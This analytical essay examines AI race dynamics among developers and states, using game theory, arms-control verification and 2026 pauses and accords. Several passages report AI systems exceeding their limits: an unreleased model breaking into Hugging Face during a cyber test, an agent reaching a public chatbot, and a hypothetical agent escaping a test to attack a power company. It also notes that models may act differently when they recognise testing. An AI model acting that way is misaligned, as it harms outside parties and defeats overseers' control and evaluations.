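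| Equal rivals, twice the uncertainty about the technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader in an unequal race | Any cost | 1.4 |
| Follower in an unequal race | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, both states race if catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above 8.9 times, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. Sharing the benefits of AI with the loser lowers both thresholds, and so does uncertainty about whether a sprint would succeed.

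In the unequal race, if catastrophe is between 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as victory is good, the leader pauses but the follower races, hoping to overtake by skipping precautions. Roussel and his co-authors call this subversion. It is the strongest theoretical argument against a leader expecting everyone else to hold back because it does.

This model gives a state more reason to hold back alone than RAND's does, because it assumes that the winner's own caution determines whether the AI is safe, so a careful state prevents disaster whenever it wins. In RAND's model, a careful state that wins against a racer still suffers the full harm from haste. This model's assumption seems right for accidents inside the winner's laboratory, but RAND's fits better if the main danger is a war, or a half-tested system that the loser has already released.

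A government that takes catastrophe to mean human extinction would surely put the harm above 8.9, while one that imagines an expensive industrial accident might put it below 1. Roussel and his co-authors argue that governments' estimates are rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. But founding an institute is a far smaller commitment than a pause, so it is weak evidence of whether a government would choose to pause. The 15% risk is a rough figure based on surveys of researchers. If the risk were 5%, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though the seven concede that the room for a pause currently looks limited.

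### Meeting the same rival again

Developers compete again with every new model, so a company that races today has to consider how its rivals will respond tomorrow. Take the prisoner's dilemma above, with payoffs of 3 for joint restraint, 5 for racing alone and 1 for joint racing. Suppose both sides hold back until one cheats. The cheat earns 5 in each period until the other detects this and responds, which takes m periods. After that, both race for ever and earn 1. Let δ be the weight that each side puts on the next period compared with the present one. Restraint pays if

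3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5(1 − δ^m) / (1 − δ) + δ^m / (1 − δ)

The left side is the value of holding back for ever. The right side is the value of cheating, first with the lead and then without it. The condition simplifies to

δ^m ≥ 0.5

The second column of the table gives the lowest δ that satisfies it when a period is one month.

| Months until the rival responds | Lowest δ | Lowest δ if the lead has a 30% chance of being decisive |
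|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

A company with a δ of 0.84 a month is very impatient, giving a profit one year away only an eighth of the weight of a profit today. Even such a company would hold back if its rivals could respond within four months. If they needed a year, a company would hold back only if it gave next year's profit at least half the weight of today's.

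Fast copying therefore helps restraint. It spreads a build-up, but it also removes most of what a rival could gain by cheating. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On these figures, restraint should be easier to sustain among American developers than between the United States and China.

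The calculation has two weak points. One is that m includes the time it takes to notice the cheating. A developer can keep a finished model secret for months, and being able to copy quickly doesn't help rivals who don't know the model exists.

The other is that even a short lead may become permanent. Suppose this happens with probability d, and the cheat then earns 5 for ever. The condition for restraint becomes (1 − d)·δ^m ≥ 0.5, and the last column of the table shows the result when d is 30%. If d is above 50%, restraint is not worthwhile however patient the rivals are. This is why people who expect the first superintelligence to give its owner a permanent lead tend to doubt that rivals will hold back, while those who expect a long series of similar models can be more hopeful.

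The competition must also have no known last round. If both sides know which model will be the last that matters, neither has anything to lose by racing to build it. Each then expects the other to race in the last round, so it has no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the present. Developers don't know when the last round will be, which makes it easier for them to hold back.

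### Tit-for-tat and mistaken signals

Racing for ever after one betrayal is a drastic punishment. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for better strategies by inviting experts to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, with the payoffs in the first table. Anatol Rapoport entered the simplest program, tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It won, and it won again in a larger second tournament whose entrants knew the result of the first.

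Tit-for-tat can never score higher than its opponent in a single match. It won because it did well with every program that cooperated, stopped cooperating with those that didn't, and started again as soon as they cooperated. The strategy is pure imitation, which shows that rivals who copy each other's every move can end up in lasting restraint and not only in an arms race.

Tit-for-tat is vulnerable to mistakes. Suppose two players using it are cooperating and one wrongly believes that the other has raced. It races in the next round, the other copies it in the round after, and they keep taking turns racing. Each then averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. A second mistake may restore cooperation or leave both racing. If mistakes are rare but never stop, the long-run average is 2.25. Players can reduce these losses by overlooking some apparent betrayals. With these payoffs, patient players can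 overlook up to a third before a rival would profit from exploiting them.

AI developers are likely to make such mistakes, because parallel development looks much like a response. OpenAI can't have trained GPT-5.5 as an answer to Mythos Preview, but a company following tit-for-tat could easily have treated GPT-5.5's release as a hostile move and retaliated. A company could also make the opposite mistake, seeing a friendly gesture when a rival stops training because its own systems have failed.

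### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards that its models need. In April 2025 the company added that it may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would do so only if it confirmed that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, judged that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still kept its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time.

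The clause covers only half of tit-for-tat. It lets OpenAI lower its safeguards after a rival has been careless, but doesn't require it to raise them when a rival becomes more careful. The conditions reduce the danger of mistaken signals, since OpenAI has to check the facts first and a public announcement would give the rival a chance to dispute them.

The wording predates Mythos Preview and may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that on 28 September the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices.

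Anthropic had also become less willing to commit to holding back alone, and in February 2026 it removed its pledge to pause unilaterally. But in September it took a different measure before its rivals did. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek wider coordination, including with authoritarian states.

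Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes them as third parties with lasting, employee-like access who report incidents and check whether a company follows its stated practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

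Altman's promise is a fairly clear case of imitation, because it followed Amodei's, referred to it, and committed OpenAI to something new. But OpenAI and Anthropic may have reached the idea partly together. Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, and InfoCom reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been working together on safety for several weeks.

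Other developers agreed to less. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, endorsed Amodei's essay in three words. He added that research was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model would protect the public from misuse, but the model would still be a standing capability, so rivals would have almost as much reason to match it as if it were released. Meta disagreed with the call to slow down.

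On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord covers internal controls and outside auditors. Signing it didn't contradict Meta's opposition to a slowdown, because an auditor can confirm that a company follows its own rules without limiting how fast it works. The accord may help rivals trust one another's safety claims, but holding back isn't part of it.

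### What developers had done by December

The next table separates what developers carried out from what they promised, and asks whether each step was a response to a rival's restraint.

| Step in 2026 | Status in early December | Response to a rival's restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses its largest planned reinforcement learning run (August) | Carried out, later ended | No, it followed OpenAI's own incident |
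| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | Begun | No, Anthropic went first |
| OpenAI admits embedded evaluators | Promised | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models (September) | Carried out | Probably not, it followed incidents |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Carried out | No, OpenAI wanted more time to meet its own standards |
| Anthropic delays training its next model from November to January | Under way | Not by Anthropic's account |
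| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Begun | No, Anthropic went first |

OpenAI made real sacrifices when it paused training, but it was responding to its own failures. In July, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused its largest planned training run of that kind while it strengthened its safeguards. Later, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, connects the September pause with a series of such incidents.

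A pause after an accident shows that a company can stop when it is worried about its own systems. It is poor evidence that the company would stop because a rival had. Such a pause also ends when the company has dealt with the problem, whatever its rivals are doing. Rivals could still have responded to OpenAI's September pause, which OpenAI said came at "a real competitive cost". A competitor following tit-for-tat would have held back too.

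On 30 November, about two months later, Anthropic announced that it was postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. He presented it as a voluntary first step towards laws that he wants to apply to everyone, and didn't describe it as an answer to OpenAI's pause. His stated reason suggests that the delay wasn't reciprocal, although the timing means it could have been.

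A company can withhold a model without slowing its development of new ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of how the company is pacing its development, but by 1 December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Withholding the earlier model may have prevented harm, but it evidently didn't stop work on a more advanced one.

Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators are at work inside Anthropic. OpenAI seems to have made no similar announcement by early December, so Altman's pledge shows that OpenAI has copied the promise, but not yet that it has acted on it. In a separate review, Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. With this access, METR estimated that Anthropic, though it was calling for a slower pace, was improving its models'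 ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The best example of rivals copying one another is still restricted release. Google held back a flagship model after Anthropic had done so, and gave the same reasons as Anthropic when it restricted its cyber model. Both companies could keep training models while limiting who could use them, which made this form of restraint much easier to copy than a pause.

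Developers also lack a shared way to tell whether a rival is holding back. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and has published its own progress on it. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. Rivals who relied on this measure could easily make the kind of mistake that ruins tit-for-tat.

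### Should a leader go first?

Amodei favors going first because he thinks good practices spread through competition, in what he calls a race to the top. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He says the effect is strongest when the company that goes first is also the leader.

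This mechanism is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, such as admitting evaluators, which a rival can do while still training models at full speed. It is less convincing for restraint that requires a larger sacrifice, such as a six-week delay. The account also comes from a chief executive describing his own company's influence.

The stag hunt offers a better argument for pausing first. With the payoffs in the first table, a rival holds back once it thinks there is at least an even chance that we will. If our visible pause raises its estimate from 40% to 60%, it has reason to pause too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same pause wouldn't change the rival's choice, because it prefers to race however much it trusts us. Pausing first is therefore partly a test of which game we are playing, and a leader several months ahead risks fairly little by pausing briefly.

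The cost may also be smaller than it looks. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. They had been trading for less than two weeks and could have risen for other reasons, but investors weren't alarmed. Some precautions are a continuing burden, though. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. A competitor that skips the monitoring can use that computing for its models.

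The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and that its rivals then copy the racing as well as the safety practices. If those practices are still inadequate, as he believes, spreading them doesn't make up for speeding everyone up. Amodei partly agrees, writing that being ahead accelerates the field and that a company can set an example without being the leader, though less effectively. So far thezvi seems to have the stronger argument, because rivals have quickly matched new capabilities but copied little restraint that would put them at a disadvantage.

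Another objection is that restraint by leaders protects their position. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, argued that calls for stricter safety could let the leading laboratories write the rules for everyone else. Competition law reflects a similar worry, and lawyers have warned that American courts might treat an agreement to slow down as an illegal limit on output. Amodei has asked the government to consider an exemption for cooperation on safety, but OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thinks none is needed. Until the legal question is settled, companies may find it legally safer to set an example of restraint than to sign an agreement.

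The China hawks think slowing down first gives away time. Amodei shares part of their concern. He rejects a full stop because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls on chips while American companies slow down. He estimates that American models are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Repeating the delay with each new model could use up the rest unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

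He has also concluded that voluntary steps aren't enough. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that he wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. The difference suggests how much further a company that favours restraint will go if the law also binds its competitors.

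Anthropic plans to start training in January, or later if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. If another leading developer postpones a training run before then and cites Anthropic's delay as the reason, holding back first will have led a rival to do the same at least once, even though it was expensive. If the others use the six weeks to catch up, Anthropic will find it harder to justify the next delay to its new shareholders.

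## Agreements between states and the problem of checking them

A constitution can't stop other countries from arming, as Madison pointed out, but a treaty sometimes can. The parties don't have to trust one another, as long as each can find out in time whether the others are cheating. Verification, or checking whether the other parties are keeping an agreement, therefore decides whether many treaties are possible.

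### Why arms control is rare

Two rivals who build up their arms together often end with the balance of power they started with and less money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to skip the build-up because inspectors would learn too much. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state could remove that fear by letting its rival's inspectors go anywhere at any time. However, an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also sees how to attack it. A deal has to be open enough to expose cheating, but not so open that the other side can use what it learns to win a war or an arms race.

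In their model, one state promises not to arm and another watches it. If we ignore a small discount for time, the promise holds when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the watching state notices an effort that hasn't yet succeeded, and k is what the effort costs. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than after getting caught. S is what both sides together save by having a deal, and so the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for keeping it. Suppose S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1.

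| Chance that secret arming succeeds in each period (λ) | Detection the deal needs (τ) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 16% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 15% | 76% |

A state that can arm quickly needs much closer watching. A deal in the second row requires inspectors who can detect 44% of efforts to arm. If those inspectors would also learn enough to make an attack worthwhile, the deal is impossible, even though both sides would gain from it. This is discouraging for AI, because a developer that already has the staff and chips can break a limit within months, and a thief who copies a finished model needs much less time.

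Iraq shows how the trade-off between allowing inspections and protecting security can end in war. By 1996 it had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the programmes ran his personal security. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials thought he was obstructing inspectors to hide weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

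A better method of inspection can make an agreement possible. In the early 1980s, the United States wanted to inspect Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, but it dropped the demand when it realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Its negotiators later proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether each departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

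Coe and Vaynman assume that a state that detects cheating will respond. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, doubts this, arguing that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The INF Treaty supports this view, since the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its opponents want to upset it. This claim is too strong, because the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the INF Treaty while the two countries were still rivals. But good inspection can't help if one side doesn't want a limit. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, similarly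 argues that we need to understand why adversaries negotiate before asking how to enforce what they agree.

### When military and civilian uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why some weapons are harder to limit than others. They rate each technology on how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones (Jervis's distinguishability was about telling attack from defence). They also rate it on how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it, which they call integration. Inspectors of a widely used technology are likely to learn secrets unrelated to the treaty.

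| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian forms look different** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles in the 1970s | Possible through spying or limited inspections, as with warships |
| **They look alike** | Possible through intrusive inspections, as with nuclear fuel | The "dead zone", as with cyber weapons and drones |

Nuclear power belongs in the bottom left because a plant that enriches fuel for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb. States nevertheless accept inspectors because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967, West Germany worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal its nuclear technology, but not its other military secrets. An inspector in an AI data centre, by contrast, could be standing next to computers used by banks, hospitals and the army. People who want an international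 agency to inspect AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects reactors tend to overlook this difference.

Weapons can become easier to distinguish from other uses of the same technology. In 1964, talks on freezing the number of ballistic missiles failed partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still stood on large, well-known launch pads. American intelligence could easily tell them apart, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits.

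Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies and found almost no agreements in the dead zone. This is suggestive, but only five of the technologies fall there, and one is the motor vehicle, which few governments probably wanted to limit. Vaynman and Volpe also made the ratings themselves. They still have a good reason to expect that agreements on AI, which they also put in the dead zone, will be difficult.

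| What an agreement would limit | Can an outsider tell military from civilian use? | How mixed are the uses? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | No, one set of weights does both jobs | Very, from office work to intelligence |
| Large data centres | The building is visible, but the work inside isn't | Very, since many serve a wide range of customers |
| Cyber tools | Rarely, since testers and attackers use the same ones | Very, across companies, police and armed forces |

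Unlike the other two, data centres could be limited without anyone having to tell military work from civilian. States could cap the total size of data centres or the number of chips in them, whatever the chips are for. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar idea for the 1920s, when the great powers could in theory have banned all motor vehicles to prevent mechanised armies. The ban would have been easy to check but would have badly damaged the civilian economy. A tight limit on AI chips has the same drawback, though a limit on further growth would do less damage than a ban.

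### Three agreements and how they ended

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons each of battleships and other large warships, limited Japan to 315,000 tons, and halted most construction for ten years. It provided for no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another" before long. The same powers failed to limit armies and aircraft. Such limits would have required inspections, which Britain opposed, partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material were.

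The Washington Naval Treaty successfully limited battleships for over a decade. Navies competed in cruisers instead, and Italy and Japan built some that exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. Spies could easily detect an extra battleship but had trouble detecting small excesses like these. Verification gave Japan's rivals time to respond, but it couldn't keep Japan in the treaty. In 1934 Japan openly gave notice that it would leave at the end of 1936.

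The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. Within about two years of signing it, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, using an ostensibly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, as cover. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat. A defector told Britain about Biopreparat in 1989, and in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

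Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans also had a secret programme until he visited their laboratories in 1991. Earlier visits might have removed one reason for the Soviet build-up, though a government willing to cheat on this scale may have had others. The Biological Weapons Convention remains in force. In 2001, the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for it, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats but would endanger defence and commercial secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets.

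In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies an advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for reasons of state. This exclusion made it acceptable to both but harder to check, because a victim who finds a hacker copying the design of a jet engine can't easily tell whether the design is meant for the air force or a company that builds airliners.

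The evidence on whether China complied is mixed. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in break-ins by Chinese hackers. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement and soon after the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking. Xi was also reorganising his armed forces, and some hackers may have become harder to detect. In late 2018 American officials accused China of breaking its promise, and the Justice Department charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. At best, the agreement reduced commercial hacking for two or three years.

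| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Number and size of large warships | Spies, attachés and newspapers | Mostly kept until Japan left openly |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Possession of a weapon | No routine checks | Massive secret Soviet violation, but still in force |
| Obama–Xi, 2015 | One motive for hacking | Each side's own investigations | Less hacking at first, then American accusations |

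A limit on large data centres would resemble the Washington Naval Treaty, while a ban on cyber-capable models would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention. The two treaties had different outcomes in large part because of what spies could see, though the Soviet Union in the 1970s was also far more closed than Japan in the 1920s.

### What inspectors could check in AI

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, and a treaty could require owners to register their chips and account for any that go missing. The register would be least reliable for chips that smugglers have already moved or that a country makes for itself.

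Large training runs are also hard to hide. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in China's proposed export rules, would occupy about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Those chips and their cooling would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as a town. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need almost eight years for the same run.

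Inspectors would still need to know what a declared data centre is doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights being trained, and the developer would keep a record of its training. Inspectors would then pick snapshots at random and repeat short stretches of the training to check whether the record accounts for them. If a developer uses 5% of its chip time for a forbidden run, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. If it uses only 1%, the chance falls to 45%. Like the sensor at the missile factory, the system is meant to reveal whether a rule has been broken and little else.

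Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as programmes for whistleblowers. Using several together would make cheating harder, because a cheater would have to defeat all of them. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of these technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to break them. A government may also suspect that a rival's monitoring device is a way into its data centre, especially given how good AI models are at finding software flaws.

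States could also agree to test models before release. An inspector could compare hashes to confirm that the released model is the one that passed. But a model might behave differently if it recognises a test, and the developer could keep a more dangerous version for itself. The agreement would not cover unreleased models, which rivals may still want to match.

Inspectors have almost no chance of finding copied weights. A model with two trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on a drive the size of a hand. A team of a dozen hackers could run it on a few rented servers. A limit on training runs also wouldn't stop a developer from improving a model it already has, as Z.ai did when it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2.

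Any fixed limit on computing becomes weaker as methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need an eighth as many in two years. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller computers.

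Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept this consequence in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Such a cluster costs around half a million dollars, so inspectors would need access to many universities and ordinary companies. They think this would work technically if states adopted it now, but concede that states lack the political will. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts that states will balk at so much access, even if they want the limit.

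A looser agreement on the largest data centres therefore looks feasible to verify within a few years if governments pay for the research. It could slow the training of new frontier models, but it wouldn't remove the cyber-capable models that already exist or show that a government has stopped using them.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The talks left out controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The White House announced a deal the same week, after Xi's visit. The deal set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident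 channel*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The White House did not say what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, public statements still had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

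The channel could still be useful. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes a test and breaks into a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials might mistake this for a state attack, and a prompt warning could stop them from retaliating. The warning would be more convincing if it came before China discovered the break-in. It would also help to include details that could be used to end the break-in, since a government behind a real attack would seldom want to reveal them.

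On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Such an exchange would not oblige either country to test anything. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th. A separate session of the dialogue was due by the end of the month, but neither government seems to have published any result from it.

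According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told CNBC the day after the meeting that the two presidents had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. The Chinese account was vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control, but he does not mention military operations in the passage it reported.

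| Step | What it asks of each side | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Talk about risks and benefits | Nothing |
| Incident channel | Warn the other of serious incidents | Nothing, though it may prevent a mistaken response |
| Exchange on testing | Share methods | Nothing |
| Shenzhen understanding | Keep people involved in military decisions | How armed forces use AI, but not what they have |

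Vaynman and Volpe recommend limiting behaviour when a technology is in the dead zone, and the Shenzhen understanding fits this advice. But they want limits on actions whose effects others can observe. An observer who sees a missile strike can't tell whether an officer considered it for an hour or approved it because a machine recommended it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine. China's armed forces want AI partly to make decisions faster than an enemy can, which adds to that pressure.

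Neither country slowed its build-up. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. But in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December, where a written definition of an incident or a major military operation would be a modest advance.

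### Threatening sabotage instead

If states can't agree on a limit, each could threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that goes too far. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear balance in which each side can destroy the other. A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance through AI would first spy on the project, then hack it to damage its training runs, and as a last resort attack its data centres or power plants. Since every state would know this, none would make the bid. They thought states were already in roughly this situation and should keep it stable by making clear which projects would provoke which response.

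The proposal's advantage over a treaty is that it needs neither inspectors nor a signature. A government would also probably consider sabotage if it believed that a rival was about to gain permanent control over it. But the threat works only if states can identify a dangerous project, and Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they may not be able to. Suppose one large project in 20 is a bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies recognise 80% of those but also wrongly suspect 10% of the ordinary ones. Of every 1,000 projects, they would suspect 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 others, so if states attacked every suspected project, about seven in ten attacks would hit an ordinary one.

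Nuclear deterrence avoids much of this difficulty, because a state retaliates after an attack it can hardly fail to notice. Sabotage has to come before the danger is certain, so it is closer to preventive war. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised doubts about the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A state that expects sabotage also has good reason to scatter its computers, bury them or work in secret, which makes its activities harder for rivals to see. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that a very large training run is difficult to scatter or hide. This is a fair answer for now, but it weakens as the computing needed for a given capability falls.

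Sabotage may also only delay a rival's program. Stuxnet destroyed around 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and later installed thousands more. The 2015 nuclear agreement set firmer limits, and inspectors watched Iran's enrichment plants under it until the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran began to break the limits. A developer that keeps copies of its weights in several places could lose less than Iran did, since it could resume training from the last copy as soon as it had working chips.

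A threat of sabotage also has to be credible when a rival crosses the line. A state that relies on such a threat needs to have hackers with access to the rival's networks, and a model able to defeat the rival's defences, ready in peacetime. The rival cannot be sure that the state will use this standing capability only against bids for dominance, so it would have Madison's reason to prepare one of its own.
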